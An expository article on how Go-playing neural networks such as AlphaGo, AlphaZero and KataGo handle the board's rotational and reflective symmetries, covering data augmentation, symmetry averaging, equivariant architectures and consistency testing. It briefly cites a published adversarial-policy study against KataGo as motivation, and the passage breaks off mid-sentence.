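# Board symmetry and adversarial weaknesses in Go-playing neural networks

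## What must a reader know about Go and the programs that play it?

Go is a board game for two players, one with black stones and one with white. They take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, and each tries to control more of the board than the other. The standard board has 19 by 19 lines. The search methods that had worked for chess failed in Go because there are too many possible moves at each turn, so Go programs stayed well below professional level until 2016 and 2017, when programs built on neural networks (large adjustable functions tuned on examples) overtook the best human players.

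A position on the square Go board means the same thing when rotated or reflected. A network doesn't have this symmetry built in, so comparing its answers on rotated and reflected boards is an easy way to check what it has learned. Such networks also have a weakness that seems quite different. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent that loses to human amateurs but beats KataGo, a program stronger than any professional. The opponent wins mainly by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones and then fail to save the ring from capture. Would a program that judged all rotations and reflections of a position alike be any harder to beat this way? To answer that, the reader needs a few rules of Go, an explanation of how the programs choose moves, and a definition of "alike".

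### The rules

Stones do not move once placed, and they leave the board only by capture. Points are adjacent horizontally and vertically, but not diagonally. Stones of one colour connected through adjacent points form a group, and the empty points adjacent to a group are its liberties. A lone stone has four liberties in the open, three on the edge and two in the corner. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures the whole group, whatever its size. A group with only one liberty left is in atari.

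An eye is an empty point, or a small empty area, that a group encloses. The opponent can capture a surrounded group with only one eye by filling its outside liberties and then the eye itself. A group with two separate eyes is safe because the opponent can fill only one per turn, and a stone that fills either eye has no liberties and captures nothing. A group that has two eyes, or is certain to get them, is alive. A group that can neither make two eyes nor connect to a living group is usually dead, even while its stones are still on the board. The exception is seki, a standoff in which opposing groups share liberties that neither player can fill without losing stones, so both groups survive. Strong players leave dead stones where they are because both sides know how the capture would go.

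A ko is a position in which the players could take turns capturing a single stone forever. The simple ko rule forbids immediate recapture, so a player who wants to retake must first make a threat elsewhere that the opponent has to answer. Superko rules forbid any move that recreates any earlier position of the whole board.

Black moves first, which is an advantage, so White receives a fixed number of points called komi, typically 6.5 or 7.5. The half point prevents ties. If the players differ in strength, the weaker one takes Black and starts with handicap stones, which are several black moves made in a row before White's first. A player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game.

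Most people play under Japanese or Chinese rules. Computer Go mostly uses a shorter set, the ten rules John Tromp and Bill Taylor give in *The game of Go*. The British Go Association's *Comparison of Some Go Rules* describes these as very similar to New Zealand's rules and not widely used, but they suit programs because they leave nothing for the players to agree on. Under their area scoring, a player gets one point for each of her stones on the board and one for each empty point from which paths of empty points lead only to her stones.

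The effect of that last clause surprises human players. Suppose Black has walled off a corner of 20 points with one hopeless white stone inside. Human players would agree that the stone is dead, remove it and give Black 20 points. If the stone is still there when the game ends, Tromp-Taylor scoring gives White one point for it, and the 19 empty points around it count for nobody because they connect to both colours. The stone therefore shifts the score by 21 points in White's favour. Black could have captured it without losing any points, because under area scoring a stone in one's own territory scores the same as the empty point it covers. A program that passes too early can therefore lose a game that any human referee would award to it.

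*The game of Go* allows players to remove dead stones by agreement after two passes, but programs normally play without that option. KataGo trains under a slightly more lenient rule. *KataGo's Supported Go Rules* defines a group as pass-alive if the opponent could not capture it even with unlimited consecutive moves. Wang and colleagues removed enemy stones from areas enclosed by such groups before scoring their games, but dead stones elsewhere still counted.

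### Policy, value and search

Nearly every strong Go program now descends from AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). AlphaZero combines a neural network that evaluates individual positions with a search that uses those evaluations to look ahead.

The network takes in the position as a stack of 19×19 grids. One grid marks one player's stones with ones and everything else with zeros, another does the same for the opponent, and others carry the recent history. Two of its outputs matter in play. The policy head gives a probability for each of 362 moves, the 361 points and the pass. The value head estimates who will win as a single number. In AlphaZero it runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, while other programs use a win probability between 0 and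 1.

The search is called Monte Carlo tree search. It grows a tree of possible continuations, starting from the current position, and each pass through the tree (a playout) normally adds one new position. At every branching the program follows the move c with the highest score. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives KataGo's version of the score as

V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √N / (1 + N(c))

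where V(c) is the average value of all the positions examined so far after move c, P(c) is the policy head's probability for c, N(c) is the number of playouts that have already gone through c, and N is the total over all the moves available at that point. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves that the policy head rates highly and the search has barely tried, and it shrinks as N(c) grows.

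The policy head strongly affects which moves the search tries. After 100 playouts, an untried move with a policy probability of 0.5 has a second term of 5.5, which is larger than the difference in value between a certain loss and a certain win, so the search will try it at once. If the probability is 0.001, the second term is only 0.011, and the search will not try the move for a long time unless the alternatives look bad. When the playouts are used up, the program generally plays the move that the most playouts went through.

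V(c) is an average, and Silver and colleagues argued that averaging over a large part of the search tree tends to cancel a network's evaluation errors, whereas the classical chess method passes the biggest error up to the top. The errors cancel only if they differ from one position to the next. If the network overrates every position in a branch for the same reason, the average will be too high as well.

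Search effort is usually measured in visits per move, the number of positions the program evaluates, counting repeats, before choosing a move. With one visit, the program does no search and plays directly from the policy head. Visits affect a program's strength so much that a win rate against it means little unless the visit count is given. Wang and colleagues estimated this effect on the Elo scale for the KataGo network they attacked. A 200-point lead on that scale corresponds to winning about three games in four, and the top human player was rated 3,845 at the time.

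| Search per move | Estimated Elo | Comparable human level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | about 2,738 | weak professional |
| 8 playouts | about 3,063 | within the world's top 500 |
| 512 playouts | about 4,500 | more than 600 points above the top player |

By these estimates, superhuman play starts at roughly 128 playouts. The figures are extrapolated in several steps from the results of another program, ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. This method assumes that if A beats B and B beats C by known margins, A's result against C can be predicted. In a separate comparison, nearly identical KataGo networks playing without search on an online Go server ranked among Europe's top 100 players, which roughly agrees with the first row. The assumption about ratings is the weakest part of the method because it can fail when an opponent is built to exploit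 one flaw. The estimates therefore best describe KataGo's strength against opponents who play ordinary Go.

### Learning from its own games

AlphaZero began with random settings and no human games. It played against itself, using 800 playouts for each move in training, and every finished game supplied examples of two kinds. For the policy head, the target was the distribution of playouts over moves that the search had produced, which is normally a better guide than the policy head's own first guess. For the value head, the target was the result of the game. Silver and colleagues adjusted the network to reduce

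(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

where z is the actual result and v the predicted one, π is the search's distribution over moves and p the policy head's, and the final term keeps the network's parameters θ from growing too large. The improved network then guides the search in the next games, which supply better targets, and so on round. In Go this took about 21 million games.

The value head is harder to train because each game provides only one result, a win or a loss, which doesn't show which part of the board decided the game. Wu eased this problem in KataGo by adding outputs that predict the final score and the eventual owner of every point. If the network misjudges a fight in one corner, the ownership error appears in that corner. In Wu's comparison runs, KataGo needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength without these extra targets.

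A network trained by self-play learns from the positions that its own games reach, and adding training targets does not remove this limit. Wu, like DeepMind, mixes random noise into the policy at the start of each search so that unlikely moves are sometimes tried, but positions that neither side has any reason to create will still be rare in the data.

Most of the research on these questions examines KataGo. Wu published its code and trained networks. The main training run in his paper surpassed ELF OpenGo after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors, using about a fiftieth of the computation that ELF OpenGo had used. Volunteers have since contributed computing time to a much longer run. In 2023, Wang and colleagues called KataGo the strongest publicly available Go program, and they chose it partly because they expected its strength to make it unusually hard to exploit. Anyone can download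 the networks, including those from earlier stages of training, so researchers can test a fixed version of KataGo on any position and repeat one another's tests.

### Eight versions of one position

A square has eight symmetries. It can stay as it is, turn by one, two or three quarter turns, or flip across one of four lines. If we number the columns of the board 1 to 19 from the left and the rows 1 to 19 from the bottom, each symmetry sends a point (x, y) to a new point by a rule, shown here with (4, 3) as an example.

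| Board symmetry | (x, y) goes to | (4, 3) goes to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | (x, y) | (4, 3) |
| Quarter turn clockwise | (y, 20−x) | (3, 16) |
| Half turn | (20−x, 20−y) | (16, 17) |
| Quarter turn anticlockwise | (20−y, x) | (17, 4) |
| Left–right reflection | (20−x, y) | (16, 3) |
| Top–bottom reflection | (x, 20−y) | (4, 17) |
| Reflection in the rising diagonal | (y, x) | (3, 4) |
| Reflection in the falling diagonal | (20−y, 20−x) | (17, 16) |

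The eight versions of a position are its orientations. Write x now for a whole position, g for one of the board symmetries and gx for the position after applying it. If f is the policy head, it ought to satisfy

f(gx) = g f(x).

Turning the board and then asking for move probabilities should give the same result as asking first and turning the answer. A network that gives the move (4, 3) a probability of 0.4 should, after a clockwise quarter turn, give 0.4 to (3, 16), and the probability of passing should not change at all. This property is equivariance. For the value head v, which produces a single number with nothing in it to turn, the requirement is

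v(gx) = v(x),

which is invariance. Dieleman, De Fauw and Kavukcuoglu (2016), in *Exploiting Cyclic Symmetry in Convolutional Neural Networks*, treat invariance as a special case of equivariance: in general the output must change in some fixed, predictable way when the input does, and "no change" is one such way. KataGo's ownership prediction is a map of the board, so it should turn like the policy.

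Equivariance constrains the probabilities a policy gives to moves, not the single move the program plays. The empty board is the same position in every orientation, so an equivariant policy must give all eight points in the right-hand column equal probability, but the program still has to pick one of them.

Go is exactly symmetric under rotations and reflections because its rules depend only on which points are adjacent, and turning or flipping a square board preserves that. Chess lacks this symmetry, since pawns move in one direction and castling differs between the two sides. A Go position also includes information about earlier moves, which must be turned or flipped along with the stones. If a ko makes (4, 3) illegal on a 19×19 board, then after a clockwise quarter turn the illegal point must be (3, 16), and under superko every earlier position has to turn as well. KataGo's input includes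 the point forbidden by ko and the locations of the last five moves; AlphaZero's includes the last eight board positions. If only the stones are turned, the network receives a different position, so a different answer is not an error.

Swapping black and white is also an exact symmetry, provided the player to move and the side that receives komi are swapped too. Wu built this symmetry into KataGo's input, which records "own" and "opponent" stones instead of black and white ones and gives komi from the point of view of the player to move. A fully swapped position therefore produces the same input as the original. AlphaZero's input has an extra grid that marks the colour of the player to move, so its network has to learn the equivalence.

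Shifting a position across the board is only an approximate symmetry of Go, because the board has edges. A stone moved from the open board to the edge loses a liberty, and a group that could have run to safety may be blocked. Silver and colleagues call the rules of Go translationally invariant, which is true of the local rules of adjacency and capture, but Blair's *Learning the game of Go with Internal Symmetry Networks* describes the game's shift invariance as approximate.

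Standard network designs match these facts rather badly. A convolutional network, the type that AlphaZero and KataGo use, applies the same small pattern detectors at every point of the board. This builds in the approximate symmetry of shifting but not the exact symmetry of rotation and reflection. Detectors for a shape and for the same shape turned on its side are separate sets of numbers, and training has to get both right.

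So a network can fail in two ways. It can give different answers for equivalent boards, an inconsistent error, or it can give the same wrong answer for all of them, a consistent one. The value head allows an exact split between the two. Let t be the true value of a position, which is the same in every orientation, and let m be the mean of the network's eight answers. Then

average of (v(gx) − t)² = (m − t)² + average of (v(gx) − m)²,

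with both averages running over the eight orientations. The last term measures how much the answers disagree, and the term before it measures how wrong they are in common.

Suppose the player to move has certainly lost, so the true win probability is 0. One network estimates 0.02 in four of the board's orientations and 0.42 in the other four. Its mean estimate is 0.22 and its average squared error is 0.088, of which 0.040 comes from the differences between orientations. Averaging the eight estimates, as many Go programs do in some form, removes that part and leaves a squared error of 0.048. A second network estimates 0.99 in all eight orientations. It is perfectly invariant, but its squared error is 0.98, and averaging does not reduce it.

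Inconsistent errors are also easier to find than consistent ones. When the answers for two orientations of a position disagree, at least one is wrong, and a tester can detect this without knowing the right answer or even how to play Go. Answers that agree can still be wrong, and to find that kind of error the tester needs the true value from another source, such as playing the position out to the end.

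## How are Go networks made to treat rotated and reflected boards alike?

Programmers can rotate or reflect the positions they give an ordinary network, in training or in play. They can also constrain the network's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, so that it must treat every orientation of a position alike. The best-known Go programs have used the first method. Researchers have used the second several times since the 1990s, but mostly in small networks or for tasks other than Go, so it is hard to say what a program like KataGo would gain from it.

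### What a convolutional network shares

A convolutional layer computes its output at each point p of the board from a small patch around p. For a 3×3 patch the rule is

o(p) = Σ w(d) · x(p + d),

where x is the input, d runs over the nine offsets from the centre of the patch, and the nine weights w(d) make up a filter. The same nine weights serve at every p, so when a shape shifts, the outputs it causes shift with it.

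The same is not true when the board is rotated. For example, a filter with ones in its middle row and zeros elsewhere gives 3 when centred on a horizontal line of three stones, but only 1 when the line is vertical. To respond equally to both, the network needs a second filter with ones in its middle column. Dieleman and colleagues observe that convolutional networks often do learn several copies of one filter in different orientations, especially when the data have rotational symmetry. These copies use extra weights, and nothing forces them to match exactly.

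The last layers of the network can add further asymmetries. Most game-playing networks follow their convolutional layers with at least one fully connected layer, where every output has its own weight for every input, according to *Spatial State-Action Features for General Games* (Soemers, Piette and colleagues, 2022). The move outputs then no longer share weights even across translations. AlphaGo Zero's policy head ends with such a layer, which connects 722 intermediate values to 362 move outputs through 261,364 separate weights. Its predecessor AlphaGo, in the version that beat Fan Hui in 2015, had no such layer in its policy network. But *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, 2016) reports that the final layer had a different bias (a constant added to the score) for each point of the board, so two corner points with identical surroundings could get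 different scores.

The importance of treating orientations alike depends on the training games. By custom, Black plays the first stone in the upper right corner, so human game records contain some orientations of an opening far more often than others. A network trained on unmodified records gets many examples of the usual orientation and few of its mirror image. In *Playing Go without Game Tree Search Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Barratt and Pan (2019) trained a 23-layer network on 53,000 professional games and averaged its outputs over all eight orientations before each move. They report that this helped in the early game because some games start in a different corner, but they give no figures for the network without averaging.

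Self-play has no such custom, but it can become lopsided by chance. If an early network slightly prefers one corner, most of its games will start there, and the next network will learn from those games.

### Turning the training data

The simplest method is data augmentation. For each training position, the programmer adds its other seven rotations and reflections to the data. The target moves are rotated or reflected in the same way, while the game result stays the same.

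For AlphaGo's policy network, Silver started from 28.4 million positions in games between strong amateurs on the KGS Go server and computed all eight orientations of each in advance, giving about 227 million examples. Training took 340 million steps with 16 random examples each, so each example came up about 24 times on average. It ran for around three weeks on 50 graphics processors.

Clark and Storkey (2014), in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, rejected augmentation because it would make training too slow. Their largest network needed four days for ten passes through the data, and they estimated that the same number of passes through eight times as much data would take almost a month. But the number of passes doesn't have to stay the same. A program can pick one random orientation each time it reads a position, which adds almost no computation per step, and AlphaGo's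 random draws from the enlarged data set have much the same effect. The network still uses training time and weights to learn the same shape in up to eight versions.

Augmentation pushes a network towards equivariance without guaranteeing it. If every position appears equally often in all eight orientations, the split of the squared error given earlier shows that replacing the eight values with their mean never increases the average error. The network with the lowest possible training error therefore gives the same value in all eight. A real network has limited capacity and training, so it only gets close to this. Augmentation also covers only positions in the training data, and Dieleman and colleagues warn that even a network that has learned an invariance perfectly on its training set may not carry it over to new examples. A Go program meets new positions in every game, and an opponent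 can steer it towards very unusual ones.

Nor does augmentation correct a wrong target. If the training data misjudge a position, the network now learns the misjudgement in eight orientations.

### One random orientation per evaluation

AlphaGo also used the board symmetries during play. Whenever its search needed to evaluate a position x, the program picked one of the eight symmetries, g, at random and ran the network on the transformed position gx. It used the value v(gx) unchanged, but applied the inverse symmetry g⁻¹ to the move probabilities f(gx) to match them to the original board, giving g⁻¹f(gx). Each evaluation still took one run of the network, and the only extra work was rearranging the input and output.

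The search then averages over orientations automatically, because V(c), the average value after move c, covers many positions, each evaluated in its own random orientation. In the earlier example, where the network outputs 0.02 in half of the orientations and 0.42 in the other half, a single evaluation differs from the mean by 0.2. If 100 positions in a branch all had errors of that kind, their average would typically deviate by about 0.02, though any error shared across orientations would remain.

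The policy benefits less because the search computes a position's move probabilities once, when it first expands the position, and then keeps them. If the policy head gives a move far too low a probability in the orientation that happened to be used, the search will explore that move too little at that position for a long time.

Randomly orienting the board before each evaluation makes the distribution of evaluations exactly equivariant, even though no single evaluation is. The network receives each of the eight versions of a position with probability 1/8, whatever the position's original orientation. So if nothing else in the program depends on orientation, rotating or reflecting the board only rotates or reflects the program's move probabilities in the same way. A trick that works in one corner will therefore work equally well, on average, in the other three.

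### Averaging at one position

A program that wants equivariance in each single answer can run the network on all eight orientations, turn the outputs back and average them. For the policy head this gives

f̄(x) = (1/8) Σ g⁻¹ f(gx),

with the sum running over the eight board symmetries. For the value head there is nothing to turn back, and f̄ is just the mean of the eight values.

The average f̄ is exactly equivariant for any f, because the network receives the same eight boards whichever way the original board is oriented. Applying a symmetry h to the board first changes the average to (1/8) Σ g⁻¹ f(ghx). As g runs through the eight symmetries, so does k = gh, in a different order, and g⁻¹ equals hk⁻¹. The average is therefore h · (1/8) Σ k⁻¹ f(kx), which is h f̄(x).

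KataGo offers a version of this for the root, the position in which the program has to move. Its example settings file, *gtp_example.cfg*, lets the user choose how many symmetries to sample and average there. If S is the random sample, |S| its size and π the policy head, the move probabilities at the root are

π_root = (1/|S|) Σ g⁻¹ ∘ π ∘ g,

where the sum runs over the symmetries in S and the small circles mean "apply the right-hand operation first". With |S| = 8 this is the full average, which is exactly equivariant and takes eight network evaluations instead of one. With |S| = 1 it is a single random orientation.

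KataGo samples without replacement, so it never picks the same orientation twice for one average. The advantage grows with sample size. For the network that outputs 0.02 or 0.42, the typical distance between the sampled average and the full average is as follows.

| Orientations averaged | Network evaluations | Typical distance from the full average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.13 |
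| 4 | 4 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 |

Eight draws with replacement would usually repeat some orientations and miss others, and would leave a typical distance of 0.07.

In the May 2024 version of the file, the default sample size was one. Another setting, on by default, randomizes the board's orientation for every network evaluation, so by default KataGo treats the root much as AlphaGo did. The file limits the search to 500 visits per move. Averaging all eight orientations at the root would add only seven evaluations, less than 1.5% of that limit. But it would make only the root's own evaluation equivariant. The positions below the root, which supply nearly all the values in the search, would each still be evaluated in one random orientation.

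Averaging at every position takes much more computation. To measure its benefit, Silver tested a version of AlphaGo's policy network with 256 filters per layer against the standard policy network, which had 192 filters and used one orientation. They played both directly from the networks' probabilities and with AlphaGo's search.

| Orientations averaged | Expert moves predicted | Time per evaluation | Games won without search | Games won with search |
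| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 55.9% | 7.1 ms | 67% | 55% |
| 2 | 56.5% | 13.9 ms | 67% | 38% |
| 4 | 56.9% | 27.6 ms | 69% | 14% |
| 8 | 57.0% | 55.3 ms | 69% | 5% |

Averaging over eight orientations raised the accuracy by 1.1 percentage points, and most of that came from the first four. It hardly changed the results without search but made them much worse with search, presumably because the programs had limited time rather than a fixed number of visits (the paper's tournaments allowed five seconds per move). A network that takes nearly eight times as long can guide far less search, and the search was already averaging over random orientations without extra computation.

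The same experiments also tested a larger network. Increasing the number of filters from 192 to 256 raised accuracy from 55.4% to 55.9% and made each evaluation take about 1.5 times as long. The larger network beat the smaller one in 67% of games played without search. Averaging raised accuracy by twice as much but win rate by at most two points, so the extra expert moves it predicts evidently did little for this network's playing strength.

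### The empty board

On the empty board, an equivariant policy must give equal probability to points that a rotation or reflection maps onto each other. On a 19×19 board, that leaves 55 distinct places for the first stone.

For each symmetry, count the points that it leaves in place. "No change" leaves all 361. Each of the three turns leaves only the centre, which makes 3. Each of the four reflections leaves the 19 points on its axis, which makes 4 × 19 = 76. The number of classes is the average of these counts over the eight symmetries:

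(361 + 3 + 4×19) / 8 = 440 / 8 = 55.

A direct count gives the same total. The centre forms one class by itself, the other points on the midlines and diagonals form 18 classes of four, and the remaining 288 points form 36 classes of eight.

The 4-4 points, which lie on the fourth line from two edges, are among the most popular first moves. They are (4, 4), (4, 16), (16, 4) and (16, 16), and they form one class. If an equivariant policy gives this class a total probability of 0.8, each point gets 0.2. No point in the class can get more than 0.25. The point (3, 4) belongs to a class of eight, so it can't get more than 0.125.

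Something outside the policy must therefore choose the corner. If the program plays the move with the highest probability, storage order or a rounding error will break the tie, perhaps in favour of the same corner in every game. Sampling avoids this, and KataGo's example file includes an early-game setting that picks randomly among the searched moves, favouring those with more visits.

Searching equivalent moves separately also wastes computation. If a program divides 500 visits evenly among the four 4-4 points, it searches the same move four times with 125 visits each. By default, KataGo searches only one move from each set of equivalent moves at the root, which reduces the 361 possible first moves to 55, plus the pass. This pruning soon stops helping because stones break the board's symmetry. After a first stone on (4, 4), only one reflection leaves the position unchanged, and the 360 empty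 points reduce to 189 distinct moves. After a first stone on (3, 4), no symmetry remains, so no moves can be pruned this way.

According to a comment in *gtp_example.cfg*, the pruning is not perfect under superko. The stones may be symmetric while the history is not, so superko can forbid a move but allow its mirror image. The file also contains experimental logic against mirror Go, a strategy in which the opponent copies each move at the point rotated 180 degrees around the centre of the board. This logic is on by default when KataGo plays and off when it analyses.

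Programs that look positions up in a table can handle the symmetries exactly by storing all eight orientations as one entry. KataGo's published opening books for small boards fully handle symmetries, including in positions affected by ko and superko. A table cannot cover the ordinary middle game on a 19×19 board, so the program has to rely on its network there.

### AlphaZero drops the symmetries

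Like AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero trained on all eight orientations of each position and evaluated each search position in one random orientation. AlphaZero, its successor, did neither. Silver and colleagues wanted one algorithm for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), and it could not assume that rotated and reflected boards are equivalent because the rules of chess and shogi are not symmetric. They left the symmetries out for Go as well, although their paper describes the rules of Go as symmetric.

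AlphaZero still beat AlphaGo Zero at Go, 60–40 in a 100-game match with one minute per move. DeepMind (2018) later reported that the final version won 61% of its games. So a program can reach superhuman strength in Go without built-in knowledge of the board symmetries, at least with the computing power DeepMind used, which included 5,000 specialized processors to generate training games.

The match is weaker evidence on whether symmetry handling helps, because AlphaZero also differed from AlphaGo Zero in other ways. For example, AlphaZero updated one network continually, while AlphaGo Zero generated its games with the best network so far and replaced it only when a new one beat it by a sufficient margin. The opponent in the 60–40 match had also trained for only three days, and Silver and colleagues note that the final AlphaGo Zero trained for 100 times as long as the AlphaZero runs they compare.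 Isolating the effect would require training the same program with and without augmentation, using the same amount of computing. A strong result in games also doesn't show that AlphaZero's network gave the same answer in every orientation. How much networks' answers vary with orientation has to be measured directly.

### Tying the weights

The alternative is to constrain the network itself. As early as 1994, researchers used self-play to train a simple convolutional network that exploited rotations, reflections and colour swaps. The network learned to predict the final territory, and the resulting program beat Wally, a simplistic handcrafted program.

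Twenty years later, Clark and Storkey made a network treat rotated and reflected boards alike by making every filter symmetric. If a filter has the same weights after any reflection, a reflected patch of the board gives the same output as the original patch, at the reflected point. Each weight must therefore equal its mirror image across the filter's vertical, horizontal and diagonal axes. Reflections combine into rotations, so these conditions cover all eight symmetries. The fully connected layer at the end needs a different condition because it has a separate weight for each pair of input and output points. For every symmetry g, the weight from point p to point q must equal the weight from gp to gq, the points to which g moves them. If every layer meets its condition, the whole network is exactly equivariant, even on positions unlike anything in its training data.

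Clark and Storkey say that this divides the number of weights by about eight. That is right for their test network as a whole, but only because of its fully connected last layer, where the number falls 7.9-fold. Going by the layer sizes they give, that layer held about 97% of the network's weights. The reduction is smaller in the filters. By the same count that gave 55 classes of points on the board, a 7×7 filter has 10 independent weights out of 49, a 5×5 filter 6 out of 25 and a 3×3 filter 3 out of 9. AlphaGo Zero consists mostly of 3×3 filters, so tying its filters in this way would divide its number of weights by about three.

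The method was tested on a network with four convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, trained to predict professional moves. With all of the techniques in use, the network chose the professional's move in 36.77% of the test positions. Without the tied weights, accuracy fell to 34.95%, and the average rank of the correct move worsened from 7.50 to 8.32. Tying the weights made more difference than any other single technique.

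Clark and Storkey did not compare tied weights with the obvious alternative, augmentation, which means training on rotated and reflected copies of each board. They had ruled it out as too slow, so the untied network apparently learned from each position only in its original orientation. The experiment therefore shows that tying weights is better than ignoring the symmetries, but not that it is better than augmentation.

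Making a filter symmetric also limits which shapes it can distinguish. A symmetric 3×3 filter has one weight a for the centre, one weight b for the four adjacent points and one weight c for the four diagonal ones. It gives a + 2b when centred on the middle stone of three in a straight line, and the same when centred on the corner stone of three in an L shape. No rotation or reflection turns one of these shapes into the other, and Go players distinguish them as a straight three and a bent three. Later layers can recover some of the difference indirectly by comparing outputs at neighbouring points.

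Dieleman and colleagues argue more generally that a network with such filters can accurately detect only fully symmetric patterns, which is too restrictive for many problems. In the AlphaGo paper, Silver accepts that the method may work in small networks but reports that it hurts larger ones, because the intermediate filters can no longer identify specific asymmetric patterns. That fits with the gain in Clark and Storkey's small network, where having fewer weights to learn may have mattered more than losing the ability to identify those patterns.

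### Networks that keep track of orientation

A network can be equivariant without symmetric filters if it applies each filter in every orientation and keeps the results in separate maps. A 3×3 filter with ones in its middle row then produces one map of horizontal lines and another of vertical lines, both from the same nine weights. Rotating the board by 90 degrees rotates both maps and swaps them. Because the maps are separate, the next layer can still distinguish horizontal lines from vertical ones.

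Dieleman and colleagues built a network that makes four copies of the input, one for each rotation, and runs the same filters on each copy. After the last convolutional layers, it combines the four sets of results, rotating them back first if the output is a map. If it combines them by averaging, the method resembles symmetry averaging, except that the average is also applied during training, so the weights can adapt to it. They then added an operation that shares information among the four copies between layers. It rotates the intermediate maps from all four copies into a common orientation and passes the whole stack to the next layer. Each filter then supplies four maps instead of one, so the network can have fewer filters.

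One of their image tests was to sort 30,336 pictures of plankton into 121 classes. Plankton float at any angle, so the right answer does not depend on rotation. The ordinary networks in the comparison also trained with random rotations, so this experiment, unlike Clark and Storkey's, compares built-in symmetry with augmentation. The errors are averages over ten training runs.

| Network | Weights | Test error (cross-entropy) |
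| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 2.84 million | 0.7035 |
| Ordinary, with half the filters in most layers | 0.82 million | 0.7462 |
| Four rotations, averaged near the end | 2.84 million | 0.6781 |
| Four rotations, exchanging maps between layers | 0.95 million | 0.6961 |

With the same number of weights, the built-in symmetry reduced the error by about 4%, and even with a third of the weights, the equivariant network was slightly better than the ordinary one. These differences are modest but larger than the variation between runs (around 0.004 to 0.005). In preliminary experiments, Dieleman and colleagues found that adding reflections usually brought no practical benefit. Taco Cohen and Max Welling arrived at the same type of network in 2016 by redefining the convolution, and their theory also covers other symmetries.

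In board games other than Go, reflecting the board can also change what a move output means. In checkers, for example, a move has a direction, so a move to the north-east must become a move to the north-west in the mirror image. *Finite Group Equivariant Neural Networks for Games* (Carroll and Beel, 2020) extends the approach of Dieleman and colleagues to handle this. The method runs each layer once for every symmetry, each time on a suitably turned and reordered input, and stacks the results. A first layer copies the input once per symmetry, and a last layer merges the copies and puts the moves in the right order. In principle, the method works for any finite set of symmetries and any type of layer.

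Carroll tested it on almost a million positions from 22,000 tournament games of checkers. The networks had ten convolutional layers and had to predict the next move. Carroll rotated and recoloured the board so that the player to move was always black and playing upwards, which left only the left–right reflection to build in. Across a wide range of sizes, the equivariant networks predicted the move more often than ordinary networks with similar numbers of weights. They also overfitted slightly less, with a smaller drop in accuracy from training positions to new ones. But Carroll does not mention giving the ordinary networks mirrored training positions, so the result may be better evidence that ignoring the symmetry hurts accuracy than that building it into the network is the best way to use it.

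Carroll leaves Go for future work but expects a significant improvement there, since Go has all eight symmetries. Carroll also acknowledges that the computation per layer rises in proportion to the number of symmetries, which for Go means a factor of eight unless the designer makes the layers smaller.

### Why strong programs kept ordinary networks

Computing time probably explains most of this. A Go program has a fixed amount of it to divide between the quality of each evaluation and the number of evaluations, and AlphaGo's results show how quickly a slower network's better evaluations stop making up for their smaller number. Equivariant designs do better than plain averaging because they reuse their weights across orientations, but they mainly reduce the number of weights and training examples needed. That helps a lot with 27,299 plankton pictures to train on, but less when a program can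 generate millions of games by playing itself and make seven rotated or reflected copies of each position with almost no computation.

Randomly orienting the board during search also provides much of the benefit of an equivariant network. It treats all corners equally on average, needs no extra evaluations and works with any network, including newer types such as the vision transformer, which processes the board as a set of patches and also lacks built-in board symmetries.

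None of these experiments compares an equivariant network with an augmented one of KataGo's size at equal thinking time. An equivariant Go network might well be stronger, because the AlphaGo paper's objection to symmetric filters does not apply to the later designs, whose filters can be asymmetric. It would also give matching outputs for all eight versions of any position, which augmentation does not guarantee for positions that never occur in self-play.

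## Do the networks give the same answer when the board is turned, and how is that tested?

The networks don't give exactly the same answer when the board is turned. Leela Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo Zero, evaluates every position in a random orientation. In *Exploring LZ's search algorithm*, a thread on the Go forum Life in 19x19, a user called xela posted a position where the network's estimated win rate ranged from 62% to 80% depending on the orientation. Nobody seems to have published a systematic measurement of this variation for a strong Go network. The large studies are about chess, where most of the board symmetries don't hold, so their results are only a rough guide to Go. But the test is simple, and anyone with KataGo can run it.

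### Testing without the right answers

Testers usually compare a program's output with the right answer, but nobody knows the right answer for most middle-game positions in Go, because the program is stronger than any player who could supply it. Software engineers call this the oracle problem. Chen, Cheung and Yiu's *Metamorphic Testing* (2020), a report that dates from 1998, proposes that testers instead run the program on several related inputs and check a relation that the right answers would have to satisfy. For example, the sine of 1.2 equals the sine of π − 1.2, so a tester who doesn't know either value can still tell that a calculator has a fault if it gives two clearly different numbers.

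Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, apply this idea to programs that outperform people. Their rules have the form

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(y₁, y₂, …),

where the x's are inputs and the y's are the true answers, which the tester doesn't need to know. For the board symmetries, P is "x₂ is x₁ rotated or reflected" and Q is "y₁ = y₂". If a network's answers break Q, at least one of them is wrong. The gap between them also sets a minimum for the error. If the network outputs 0.62 for one orientation and 0.80 for another, then at least one answer is off by 0.09 or more, wherever the truth lies.

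A violation doesn't show which answer is wrong, and a program can pass the test even if its network's answers change with the board's orientation. In the same thread, a user called dfan described a program that sorts the eight orientations of a position by a fixed rule and always gives the network the first one. Such a program would give the same answer for all eight using only one evaluation, but that answer would be no better than the network's answer for the orientation it was given.

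### Four measures of disagreement

Let p_g = v(gx) be the win probability that the network gives for position x after the board symmetry g. The simplest measure of how much the eight values differ is the range, the largest minus the smallest. The standard deviation uses all eight, and its square is the disagreement term in the earlier split of the squared error. Both measures become insensitive when the probabilities are near 0 or 1. Estimates of 0.990 and 0.999 differ by less than one percentage point, yet the first implies ten times as many losses. Comparing the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), or the predicted score works better for lopsided positions.

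For the policy head, the tester turns each output back to the original board, q_g = g⁻¹f(gx), and compares any two of the results, q and r, with

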